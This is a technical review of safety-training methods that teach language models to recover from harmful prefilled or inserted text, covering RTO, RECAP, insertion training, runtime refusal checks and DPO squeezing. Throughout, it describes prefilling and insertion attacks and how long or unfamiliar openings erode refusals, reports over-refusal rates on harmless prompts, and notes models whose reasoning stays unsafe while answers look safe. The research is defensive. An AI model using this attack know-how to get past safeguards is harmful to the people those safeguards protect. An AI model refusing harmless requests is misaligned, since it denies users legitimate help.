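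The reason RTO works so well is less clear. It trains the model to switch to a refusal at many more points in a response, but it also always teaches the same word, "sorry", and adds a loss term for every harmful token, which gives it a lot of weight in the total loss. A model that had just become more likely to say "sorry" anywhere would also do well on these tests. DeRTa's over-refusal is consistent with that explanation, since refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. But when Yuan and colleagues added 200 XSTest prompts to the training data, over-refusal on the remaining prompts dropped to 18.0% while the average attack success rate rose only to 13.2%, so indiscriminate apologizing can't account for most of the gain. The fix may work less well on other harmless prompts, because the training and test prompts came from the same small collection.

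The models did learn to refuse later in a reply. Under ordinary safety training, about 20% of the refusal words in safe replies came after the start, compared with 50% to 55% for the DeRTa variants. With RTO, 22.3% of replies had a refusal word beyond the thirtieth token. Late refusals complicate scoring because the judges didn't count an answer as unsafe if it gave only partial information that the user couldn't act on. Yuan and colleagues therefore rescored the answers, counting any harmful step as a failure, and found that the model had nearly always refused before giving one.

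They also trained a model with DPO on the same responses, using the safe ones as preferred answers and the harmful ones as rejected answers. On Llama-3-8B, the DPO model had an average attack success rate of 51.2% over five attacks, compared with 9.6% for DeRTa. Including the harmful text in training was therefore not enough to match DeRTa. A possible reason, based on Lyu and colleagues' account of confidence, is that DPO lowers the probability of tokens that the model rates as likely, while RTO raises the probability of a word that the model rates as very unlikely at that point, which gives a larger gradient.

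### Rewarding the model's own recovery

Both of these methods specify exactly how the model should recover. RECAP, the method in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), leaves that to the model. RECAP first appeared in October 2025 and is designed for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before the final answer. It supplies the beginning of the chain of thought, not the beginning of the answer.

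They first measured how much supplied reasoning affects the safety of such models' answers, and found that the models mostly followed it. They used distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on R1's outputs, and took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe one. When the 32-billion-parameter version continued from those words, its share of safe answers on 313 harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. A 7-billion-parameter version improved from 35.9% to 63.6% when it continued from the 32B model's reasoning. Qwen3-4B, which was safer than any of the distilled models at 95.2%, dropped to 84.4% when it continued from the 32B model's reasoning.

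RECAP turns this weakness into training material, as follows:

1. Before training, other models write flawed reasoning. For each harmful request, a 7B distilled model writes five chains of thought, and a safety classifier picks out an unsafe one. For harmless requests, a version of that model fine-tuned to be overcautious writes reasoning that leans towards refusal.
2. For half of the safety and over-refusal prompts, the developer places up to 500 words of this reasoning at the start of the model's chain of thought. The other half start clean.
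3. The model continues each prompt 16 times, finishing the reasoning and writing an answer.
4. Scoring models grade only the final answer, for safety if the request was harmful and for helpfulness if it was harmless.
5. An update makes the better continuations more probable and the worse ones less so.

"Better" means better than the other continuations of the same prompt. If $R_i$ is the reward of continuation $i$, its advantage is

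$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 continuations recover and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The advantage is then about 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. These values go into the objective of DAPO, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\;\sum_{t=\ell+1}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\right]$$

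Here $o_i$ is the whole output, $\ell$ is the length of the supplied opening, and $N$ is the number of tokens the model generated across the group. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far in one round.

RECAP changes this formula only by starting the inner sum at $\ell+1$, which leaves the supplied tokens out of the update. If they were included, each successful recovery would push up the probability of the unsafe reasoning before it, and each failed continuation would push it down. These effects would cancel at the first step, because the advantages in a group sum to zero, but after that clipping would affect them differently. The model also didn't choose the supplied tokens, so there is no reason to adjust how likely it is to write them.

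The method works only if the model can already recover from the supplied opening at least occasionally. With a pass-or-fail reward, a group in which all 16 continuations fail provides no training signal, and the algorithm discards it. A model that recovers 10% of the time will have at least one success in about 81% of groups, but one that recovers 0.1% of the time will have one in fewer than 2%. Peng and colleagues' models began far above that lower rate. Before any safety training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version answered safely 45% of the time after unsafe reasoning.

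### Results with and without supplied reasoning

Peng and colleagues trained two distilled models on 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful ones, 1,000 harmless ones that tend to provoke refusals, and 3,000 mathematics problems. The main baseline is plain DAPO on the same prompts without supplied reasoning. The first four rows of the table give the percentage of safe answers, and the last gives the percentage of helpful answers to harmless prompts.

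| Test | Llama-8B, original | Llama-8B, DAPO | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, DAPO | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| StrongREJECT, unsafe reasoning supplied | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Fortress | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| XSTest, helpful answers | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

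Ordinary reinforcement learning left almost no room for improvement on plain harmful requests. RECAP did better when the test supplied unsafe reasoning. More surprisingly, it also did better on WildJailbreak and Fortress, two sets of disguised requests where the model started its reasoning from scratch, so training the model to recover from flawed openings also helped against attacks that didn't supply one. Mathematics scores stayed about the same. Three human annotators checked a sample of 250 answers and judged 92.8% of RECAP's and 82.0% of DAPO's to be safe, close to the automatic judge's results.

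The unsafe reasoning in the main test came from a 1.5B distilled model and the training reasoning came from its 7B sibling, so the two probably sound much alike. A separate experiment by Peng and colleagues is more convincing because it used training reasoning from a different model family. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B on flawed reasoning from Llama-3.2-1B and another on reasoning from the 7B model. When given unsafe reasoning on StrongREJECT, both versions answered safely 99.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for plain DAPO.

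Three ablations on the Llama model show which features of the openings matter. The content of the opening made the largest difference:

| Supplied reasoning in training | StrongREJECT, plain | StrongREJECT, unsafe reasoning supplied | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.5 |
| None | 97.4 | 82.4 | 63.4 |
| Safe | 71.9 | 57.8 | 33.9 |

Training with safe openings worked much worse than training with no openings. When the safe reasoning was already provided, the model could earn its reward by continuing it, so it learned little about reaching a safe answer on its own. An opening the model didn't write is therefore useful only if the model has to depart from it. In this ablation, the unsafe training reasoning came from the same 1.5B model as the test reasoning, which may make the results in the middle column look too good. But the training conditions ranked in the same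 order on WildJailbreak, which supplied no reasoning.

The share of safety prompts with a supplied opening also mattered. Raising it from 25% to 75% increased safe answers on WildJailbreak from 67.2% to 85.8%, but at 100% the figure fell to 80.4%. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model which always starts from someone else's reasoning doesn't learn to begin safely by itself. Qi and colleagues had also kept half of their safety examples free of harmful openings. Only the safety prompts had supplied openings, and using more of them made the model less helpful on harmless prompts. Openings of 500 words gave the highest share of safe answers, or tied for it, on three of the four safety tests, but the model was most helpful on harmless prompts after training with 100-word openings. Helpfulness on XSTest was 91.2% with 500-word openings and 86.8% with 700-word openings.

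The extra compute needed depends on whether a developer already uses reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs for the 8B model and 64 for the 14B model, whereas Qi and colleagues' experiments each fit on a machine with four GPUs. Most of that difference comes from reinforcement learning in general, and a developer who already runs it only has to add the flawed reasoning, which needs to be written once. Peng and colleagues also describe the number of tokens generated when the model is in use as comparable to DAPO's, which is true for mathematics. On plain StrongREJECT requests, however, the 14B model's average output grew from 371 tokens to 554, mostly because its final answers became longer.

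### Imitated recoveries and discovered ones

Both versions start training from a state that the model would rarely reach by itself, but they differ in what follows. A supervised recovery example fixes every word of the refusal, and the model has to copy it even if it would never recover that way. In RECAP, the model writes its own continuation, so the continuation is on-policy given the opening. The model might question the purpose of the request, point out that the plan is illegal, or finish the thought and then decline, and training strengthens whichever of these led to a good answer. This also lets RECAP teach the model to move from needless caution to a helpful answer, which a fixed refusal can't teach.

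Some evidence suggests that RECAP's models reconsider during their reasoning. On WildJailbreak, the RECAP model stopped to reflect in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% for plain DAPO. When the model continued from supplied unsafe reasoning, 68.9% of its first reflections came after the first quarter of its own text. A model that had only learned to detect where the supplied text ended would have reflected sooner.

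It is still unclear whether it is better for a model to discover recoveries than to imitate them, because none of these experiments compares the two kinds of training on the same model, requests and openings. The nearest comparison in Peng and colleagues' work is with Backtracking, a 2024 method that uses supervised examples and DPO to teach a model to emit a reset marker and start its reply again. When the 8B model was given unsafe reasoning, 67.5% of its answers were safe with Backtracking, compared with 79.2% with plain DAPO and 98.7% with RECAP. But the methods differ in more than the source of the recovery, since Backtracking restarts the reply and RECAP continues it.

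Rewarding only the final answer also lets the model recover very late. In an extreme test, Peng and colleagues supplied the entire chain of thought and let the model write only the answer. RECAP's 8B model still answered safely 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% for DAPO. This is good for the user's safety, but it means the model can ignore its reasoning as well as correct it.

In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) trained two models with RECAP and judged their reasoning separately from their answers. They counted a chain of thought as safety-aware if, in at least one sentence, the model recognized the harm and used that to refuse, stop or redirect. When an 8B Qwen3 model was given unsafe reasoning, RECAP raised its rate of safe answers from 87.9% to 99.4%, but safety-aware reasoning rose only from 53.4% to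 57.8%. In a 14B model, safety-aware reasoning rose much more, from 32.9% to 70.9%. So rewarding final answers can improve the reasoning, but doesn't do so reliably.

Their own method, SARA, keeps RECAP's supplied openings and bases half of the reward on the reasoning, with more credit the earlier the model recognizes the harm. It raised safety-aware reasoning to 75.1% on the 8B model and 77.0% on the 14B model, but gave slightly fewer safe answers (97.4% and 95.9%). The supplied openings improved SARA's results under prefilling but worsened them on ordinary prompts. This is less favorable than what Peng and colleagues found, which suggests that the benefit for ordinary prompts depends on the rest of the training setup.

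RECAP's ablations also don't test the most obvious alternative source of flawed reasoning, the model itself. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected unsafe reasoning from the model during training, cut it off where a monitoring model first flagged it, and used these fragments as the openings. They compared this with their own reimplementation of RECAP on three models. RECAP beat plain DAPO by 1 to 7 percentage points on all four jailbreak tests for the two older distilled models, but was slightly worse than DAPO on all four for Qwen3-8B. On WildJailbreak, for example, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers 80.2% of the time after training with RECAP, 82.8% with DAPO and 95.1% with openings from its own reasoning.

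Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fixed stock of another model's mistakes covers too few of the mistakes that a stronger reasoner makes. But their experiment changes several things at once, because they also update the openings as the model trains and end each one at the first sign of trouble instead of at a set length. Their conclusion is also in tension with Peng and colleagues' result for Qwen3-4B, where RECAP beat DAPO by about 10 points on WildJailbreak with openings from either of two outside models. The two teams used different training prompts and judges, so the disagreement may come from the setups as much as from the models.

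## Openings, lengths and positions that training did not contain

Every recovery method trains on a finite set of harmful openings, but an attacker can supply any text. How well the training generalizes therefore depends on what the model learned from that set. It may have learned a rule, such as stopping whenever the reply so far helps with something harmful, or a list of cues, such as stopping when "Sure, here is" follows a dangerous-sounding request. Either would lower the training loss and pass a test whose openings resemble the ones in training.

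| Reply so far | A model that learned a rule about harm | A model that learned a list of cues |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar opening, harmful request | refuses | refuses |
| Harmful text of an unfamiliar kind | refuses | continues |
| Familiar opening, harmless request | continues | refuses |

Only tests like those in the bottom two rows can distinguish the two models. An opening can be unfamiliar in its wording, its length, or the position of the harmful text in the reply. Real models probably fall between the two columns, so it is useful to know how quickly recovery weakens as openings become less like those in training.

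### Longer openings and later positions

Lyu and colleagues measured this in June 2026 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the 256 triplets from Qi and colleagues' experiment. They trained one version of the model on plain refusals, one on refusals that follow the first 50 tokens of a harmful response, and one on refusals that follow a harmful passage inserted partway through another refusal. They also trained all three on ordinary instructions, with equal weight.

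The tests used HEx-PHI requests and harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens. In half of the tests, the reply opened with the harmful passage, which is ordinary prefilling. In the other half, the reply began as a normal refusal and the harmful passage followed at a random point. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Place of the harmful passage in the test | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
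|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | Start of the reply | 75.3 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 84.3 |
| Plain refusals | Inside a refusal | 76.6 | 80.4 | 83.6 | 85.8 |
| Harmful openings | Start of the reply | 3.8 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 20.9 |
| Harmful openings | Inside a refusal | 18.4 | 22.3 | 27.6 | 34.3 |
| Harmful insertions | Start of the reply | 6.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 21.2 |
| Harmful insertions | Inside a refusal | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5.9 |

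The plain-refusal model, trained on the same requests and refusals without harmful openings, provides the control that Qi and colleagues' experiment lacked. Prefilling still succeeded against it at least 75% of the time, so extra refusal training alone can't explain why recovery examples help against prefilling.

The model trained on openings had only 50-token openings in its training data. Its failure rate rose gradually from 9.0% at 50 tokens to 20.9% at 100. Even at 100 tokens, it failed only a quarter as often as the model trained on plain refusals. Training with varied lengths, as Qi and colleagues did, might well keep the failure rate lower. Lyu and colleagues mention this variant but did not test it.

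Moving the harmful passage into the middle of a refusal weakened recovery more. Lyu and colleagues call the transfer poor, which seems too harsh, because training on openings still cut the success rate by 76% for the shortest passages and 60% for the longest, compared with training on plain refusals. A model that had only learned to distrust the first words of a reply would not have done so well at positions that its training never contained.

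An attacker who can insert text in the middle of a reply can normally prefill it too, and the two attacks worked about equally well against the model trained on plain refusals. Insertion is therefore an added threat mainly to models that already have recovery training. A model could also drift from a refusal into harmful help without any attacker, though these tests don't measure how often that happens.

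The scoring is crude because it counts an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contain none of a set of refusal phrases. A harmless continuation without such a phrase is therefore scored as a successful attack, and a harmful step followed by an apology as a failed one. Since all three versions trained on stock refusals, the absolute rates are less reliable than the differences between versions.

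### Training on the worst of 32 positions

The insertion method looks for the position where the current model is most likely to go wrong. For each triplet $(x,r,h)$, it chooses 32 random points in the refusal. At each point $i_j$ it cuts the refusal and appends the first 50 tokens of the harmful response, which gives a partial reply $s_j=(r_{\le i_j},\,h_{\le 50})$. It then trains the model to produce the whole refusal after the worst of these partial replies:

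$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,r,h)}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,s^*)\big],\qquad s^*=\arg\max_{s\in\{s_1,\dots,s_{32}\}}\Phi_\theta(s)$$

The score $\Phi$ compares how readily the model would continue the harmful text with how readily it would start refusing again:

$$\Phi_\theta(s)=\frac{1}{n}\log\pi_\theta(h_{51:50+n}\mid x,s)\;-\;\max_{c\in C}\frac{1}{|c|}\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x,s)$$

The first term is the average log probability of the next $n$ tokens of the harmful response. The second is the same average for the most probable phrase in $C$, a set of four short refusal phrases such as "I cannot fulfill". If, after one partial reply, the model gives the harmful tokens a typical probability of 0.5 and the tokens of the best refusal phrase 0.1, the score is $\log 0.5-\log 0.1\approx 1.61$. If the probabilities after another partial reply are 0.3 and 0.4, the score is about −0.29. Training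 uses the first partial reply, which scores higher.

Lyu and colleagues modeled this on adversarial training, which alternates between finding the hardest input and training on it. Normally the search maximizes the same loss that the update minimizes. Here the search maximizes $\Phi$, while the update minimizes the loss on the refusal. The search therefore selects the position where the model most favors harm over refusal, which may not be where the refusal loss is highest.

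Training on insertions cut the success rate inside refusals to between 2.7% and 5.9%. At the start of the reply, the resulting model did about as well as the one trained specifically on openings, with differences of 0.3 to 2.7 points, and it weakened in the same way as openings got longer. Longer passages inside a refusal made little difference, perhaps because the model could more easily return to a refusal that was still in the text.

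Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other models. Each cell gives the success rates for 25-token and 100-token passages.

| Model | Training | Start of the reply | Inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful openings | 1.3 to 29.0 | 18.3 to 35.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful insertions | 1.6 to 23.1 | 1.9 to 10.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Harmful openings | 7.1 to 22.6 | 13.2 to 24.8 |
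| Gemma-2-9B | Harmful insertions | 13.8 to 29.2 | 0.3 to 6.6 |

Both models recovered much better inside refusals after training on insertions. On Gemma, however, prefilling at the start succeeded about 5 to 7 points more often at every length. Evidently, spreading a fixed amount of training over more positions can weaken protection at the start, the most exposed position.

It is unclear how much the search contributes. Lyu and colleagues did not compare the worst of 32 positions with a single random one, so the whole benefit may come from varying the position. They also report that the insertion-trained Llama-2 resists attacks on the prompt. For example, the success rate of optimized suffixes on 200 HarmBench requests fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. But they compared it with the original chat model, so additional refusal training could explain part of the drop. They give no results for harmless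 requests, so the last row of the first table remains untested.

### Openings of hundreds or thousands of tokens

Much longer openings are a harder test. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and collected answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then prefilled other models' replies with up to 2,500 tokens of these answers and checked the next 50 tokens for a refusal phrase.

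Refusal rates fell quickly in models without recovery training. On AdvBench requests, 25 tokens lowered the refusal rates of open models from nearly 100% to below 10%. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with Qi and colleagues' recipe, which covers openings of up to 100 tokens. It refused about 90% of the time after 100-token openings. After 500-token openings, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while the original Gemma refused at most 1.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery training only moves the point of failure further into the reply. The numbers support a weaker claim, because about half of the protection remained at five times the length of the longest opening used in training. However,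 an attacker who can choose the length can still exploit the drop in refusals.

Newer models are also vulnerable to these openings. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and two models from 2026, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B. Attacks succeeded at most 10.1% of the time with plain harmful requests, 54% to 89% with a short fixed opening, and 83% to 94% with a 500-token opening.

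Zhang and colleagues also tested four attacks that alter only the prompt, so any harmful text in the reply is the model's own. On 50 AdvBench requests, recovery training reduced the average attack success rate from 47.0% to 12.0% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 76.5% to 62.5% on Gemma-2-9B. For one method that automatically rewrites prompts, the success rate on Gemma was 92% before the training and 94% after it. The same training had taught Gemma to recover from most 100-token harmful openings written by another model. Learning to recover from another model's harmful text therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will recover from its own, although the altered prompts may also have made the harm harder to recognize.

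### Recognizing harm without acting on it

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't change the model's weights. Chat models mark the start of each reply with a few special tokens, called the assistant header. Their system inserts this header again at regular intervals during the reply and lets the model write up to 20 tokens on a separate branch. If a refusal appears there, the system returns it and stops. Otherwise it discards the branch and continues the reply.

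After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused between 79% and 94% of the time with this check and almost never without it. An approximate version for Claude Sonnet 4 brought refusals back to at least 90% at every length tested. The weights and the harmful text were the same in both conditions, so the model must already have been able to detect the harm. It just didn't refuse during ordinary writing, which fits the shallow-alignment account.

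They also trained a linear classifier, a weighted sum of the values in the model's internal state at the inserted header, to detect harm. Across several model families, it was more than 99.5% accurate on validation data. It did worse when applied to the last ordinary token of the reply instead. Used as a stopping rule, it kept refusal rates near 100% for openings of up to 2,500 tokens.

This result is somewhat less convincing because a jailbroken GPT model wrote both the classifier's harmful examples and the test openings, while the harmless examples came from public chat datasets. The classifier could therefore have partly learned to recognize that model's writing. The results for attacks on the prompt remove much of this concern, because there the tested model wrote the harmful text itself, and the classifier still cut the average attack success rate on Gemma from 76.5% to 2.0%.

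A classifier can find information in a model's state that has no effect on what the model writes. Yang and colleagues come closer to showing cause and effect. They used the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates which words an internal state makes more likely later in the text, to track signals for refusal-related and harm-related words. Both signals weakened as the model read a harmful opening. By the end of the opening, the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests, but the harm signal had not. The refusal signal then recovered more strongly in attacks that failed than in those that succeeded.

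They then restored the refusal signal while the model read the opening and wrote its reply, setting the target level from the state just before the opening. With 500-token openings on StrongREJECT requests, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to at most 0.3% on three models, and from 90.7% to 11.5% on Qwen3-8B. Random changes applied by the same rule left success rates of 53% to 81% on three of the four models, which suggests that the refusal signal itself mattered in those three. On Gemma 4, random changes worked almost as well as restoring the signal, so that result is weak evidence about the cause.

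If models already recognize harmful text deep in a reply, recovery training may teach them little about what is harmful and may mainly strengthen the connection between recognizing harm and refusing at positions where refusals are rare. This would help explain how 256 triplets could teach Llama-2 to recover from another model's wording, and why recovery weakens at lengths and positions absent from its training. Fine-tuning results also fit this explanation. After 50 updates on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%, but the classifier still produced refusals more than 99% of the time after 1,000 such updates to the original model.

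Acting on this recognition more often can also cause needless refusals. Zhang and colleagues report that on XSTest's safe prompts, the header check wrongly stopped 6.2% of Gemma-2-9B's replies and the classifier 0.4%. These figures count only the stops made by the checks and leave out refusals that the model writes anyway. Yang and colleagues, who were testing the checks as competitors to their own method, counted all refusals and got much less favorable results:

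| Refusals of safe XSTest prompts (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 7.6 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| Header check | 40.8 | 37.6 | 48.0 |
| Classifier at the header | 8.4 | 60.4 | 40.8 |
| Restored refusal signal | 7.6 | 16.0 | 6.4 |

So the header probably works partly by making the model more ready to refuse in general, although the two teams used different models and their implementations may differ. All of these defenses also require control over the software that runs the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without these defenses, leaving only what training built into it.

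### New wording

Wording is the hardest of the three to test, because there is no simple measure of how different two openings are. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) at least separates the openings used in training from those used in testing. Its method mainly defends against edits to a model's weights that remove its ability to refuse, but its training loss includes a recovery term. For each harmful request, training draws one of 86 affirmative openings at random and teaches the model to follow it with the refusal that the original model gave to the plain request. The openings range from formal to terse and include numbered steps, headings and the beginnings of code blocks, as well as phrases such as "Certainly, here is".

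The test openings are not on the training list. Some are an acceptance phrase followed by a colon and a line break, and others turn the request into a title. The harmful requests are also new. A classifier scores each reply for harm from 0 to 1, so the results are harm scores rather than attack success rates.

Averaged over eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, the harm score under prefilling fell from 0.339 without a defense to 0.036 with the full method. Brugere and colleagues tested the recovery term separately on Qwen2.5-7B:

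| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Harm score under prefilling |
|---|---|
| No defense | 0.101 |
| Full method without the recovery term | 0.062 |
| Full method | 0.022 |
| Full method without its main term against weight edits | 0.010 |

The recovery term accounts for about half of the improvement, and it seems to work at least as well without the method's main term. Qwen was a poor choice for this ablation, though, because its score was already low. The term had a larger effect when Brugere and colleagues added it to ReFAT, a defense that trains against disruption of the model's internal refusal signal. ReFAT alone had raised Qwen's score to 0.532, and the recovery term lowered it to 0.199, still about twice the undefended score. How much the openings help evidently depends on the rest of the training.

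The test openings differ from the training list more in phrasing than in kind. An acceptance phrase with a colon closely resembles "Sure, here is". The title form looks less familiar, but the training list also contains headings. More importantly, the openings signal agreement but contain no harmful instructions. A model could pass by ignoring them and judging the request, which it would often have refused anyway. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a model would recover after several sentences of harmful advice. Brugere and colleagues also didn't vary the size or variety of the list, so it is unclear whether training on 86 openings worked better than training on five would have.

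A better test would leave a whole kind of opening out of training. Developers could, for example, train only on harmful prose and then test on harmful code, dialogue or text in another language at the same length. They would also need to test harmless replies in those formats, to check that the model hadn't just learned to refuse whenever a reply looked unusual. Lyu and colleagues' insertion test comes closest, because it leaves out a kind of position while keeping the same source of harmful text. At the 50-token length used in training, changing the position alone raised the failure rate from 9.0% to 22.3%.

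## Pushing down harmful responses the model would not write

Recovery training uses harmful text only as context, whereas DPO uses it as the rejected response and directly lowers its probability. If someone else wrote the harmful response, the model was already very unlikely to produce it, so DPO can lower its probability very little. The update still changes the model, and much of that change can affect responses outside the training pair.

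### What a negative does to other responses

To see why, treat each complete response to a request as one option, with a logit $z_j$ and a softmax probability $p_j$. If option $n$ is the negative, its log probability depends on the logits as follows:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_n}{\partial z_n}=1-p_n,\qquad \frac{\partial \log p_n}{\partial z_j}=-p_j\quad (j\neq n)$$

A step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log p_n$ subtracts $\eta(1-p_n)$ from the negative's logit and adds $\eta p_j$ to the logit of every other response $j$, so responses that are already likely get the largest increases.

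Suppose a model has four possible responses to a harmful request, one of which is a harmful answer that a person wrote. The table shows their probabilities before and after one step with $\eta=1$.

| Response | Before | After pushing down the handwritten answer | After pushing down the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own harmful answer | 0.700 | 0.799 | 0.594 |
| Refusal | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.278 |
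| Another harmful answer | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.127 |
| Handwritten harmful answer | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |

Pushing down the handwritten answer raises the total probability of a harmful answer from 0.80 to 0.86, whereas pushing down the model's own harmful answer lowers it to 0.72. In the first case, the probability of the model's own harmful answer rises by about 0.10. The handwritten answer had a probability of only 0.001, so nearly all of this gain comes from the refusal and the other harmful answer, whose logits rose by less.

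For small steps, a simple formula gives the change for any response other than the negative:

$$\Delta\log p_j\approx\eta\Big(p_j+p_n-\sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

The sum of squares is about 0.54, so the refusal becomes more likely only if the negative has a probability of at least 0.34. Even the other harmful answer, which the model gives with probability 0.1, is below that threshold and would be a poor choice of negative.

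The example leaves out the other half of a DPO pair, which raises the refusal. If both responses were options in the same softmax, the $p_j$ terms would cancel, so the refusal's logit would rise by $\eta$, the negative's would fall by $\eta$, and the others would not change. With $\eta=1$, the refusal would reach 0.40 with the handwritten answer as the negative and 0.60 with the model's own answer. But real replies share a softmax only up to the first token where they differ. After that, the terms no longer cancel, because training lowers harmful tokens after a harmful opening and raises refusal tokens after a refusal opening.

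A response can also be very unlikely as a whole even when most of its tokens are likely. Lyu and colleagues found that the average next-token probability in stored responses was around 0.5 after the first few positions. The problem should therefore come mainly from the tokens that the model would rarely choose. Training also pushes those tokens down hardest, because the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$.

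Most importantly, a real network uses the same weights to produce every response, rather than a separate logit for each. Making one harmful answer less likely may therefore also make similar answers that the model would write itself less likely. That would help, but the same training may also make refusals less likely.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this shift towards the most likely option the squeezing effect. They prove that, in a simple softmax classifier, a training step that penalizes one class always raises the probability of the most likely other class. They also show that the remaining classes tend to lose more probability when the penalized class is less likely and when the model starts out more confident.

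They illustrated this with a 50-class classifier by pushing down the probability of one class, the negative. When all classes were about equally likely, the negative's lost probability spread evenly over the others. When a few classes were likely and the negative was the most likely of them, the other likely classes gained probability. When the negative had a probability of about 0.00001, only the most likely class gained, and even the next most likely classes lost probability.

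Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO on 5,000 stored pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by AI. During training they tracked the probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences. Over eight passes through the data, all of these became less likely, including the preferred responses. The lost probability went to the model's most likely tokens. The total log probability of the most likely token at each position of the preferred response rose from −113 to −63.

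The probability of rephrased rejected responses fell faster than that of rephrased preferred ones, although neither was in the training data. This benefit of shared weights suggests that a handwritten harmful answer can teach a model something about answers with similar content. Ren and Sutherland also suggest that squeezing helps explain why on-policy DPO often works better, but they tracked these probabilities only during DPO on stored responses.

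Squeezing raises the probability of responses that are already likely, whether or not they are harmful. If the first two probabilities in the four-response example were swapped, so that the refusal started at 0.70, pushing down the handwritten answer would raise the refusal to 0.80. As in that example, a model with shallow alignment is most likely to refuse at the start of a reply. After a harmful opening, it is usually most likely to continue. Pushing down harmful responses written by others could therefore strengthen refusals at the start, where they are already strong, and weaken them after a harmful opening, where the model most needs practice.

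One measurement fits this prediction. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, found that refusal text placed after a harmful opening had a lower probability in a model trained with DPO than in the original model. They did not test whether squeezing was the cause.

Later work found similar problems in reinforcement learning. *SPS* (2026) describes squeezing in GRPO, which, like DAPO, scores each response against others to the same prompt. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) studied why training can collapse when the samples are out of date. An early warning sign was a token in a negative response that had become very unlikely under the current model. The token itself did little of the damage, but the model would no longer reach the text that followed it. Updates on those later tokens could be unsafe even when the tokens were not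 especially unlikely in themselves. A harmful response by another author may well contain such an unlikely token within its first few words.

GRPO has some built-in protection against this. According to a proof in *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), the boost to other tokens also scales with the current probability of the token being pushed down, so it fades as that token becomes rarer. DPO weights its updates by how far the probabilities of the two responses have moved relative to the reference model, so every pair starts with the same weight, however unlikely its harmful response is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found that, in models that process images and text, this weighting is often too weak to limit the effect of "easy negatives", which the model already rates as poor.

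### When training on refusals makes a model comply

A negative can also do harm when the model might well write it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response loses probability even though the DPO loss falls. This can happen because the loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses. The loss falls, for example, if the preferred response becomes 10 times less likely and the rejected one becomes 1,000 times less likely.

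Displacement can be harmless if the probability goes to other good responses. To see where the probability went, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-word responses. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", became more likely to answer "No".

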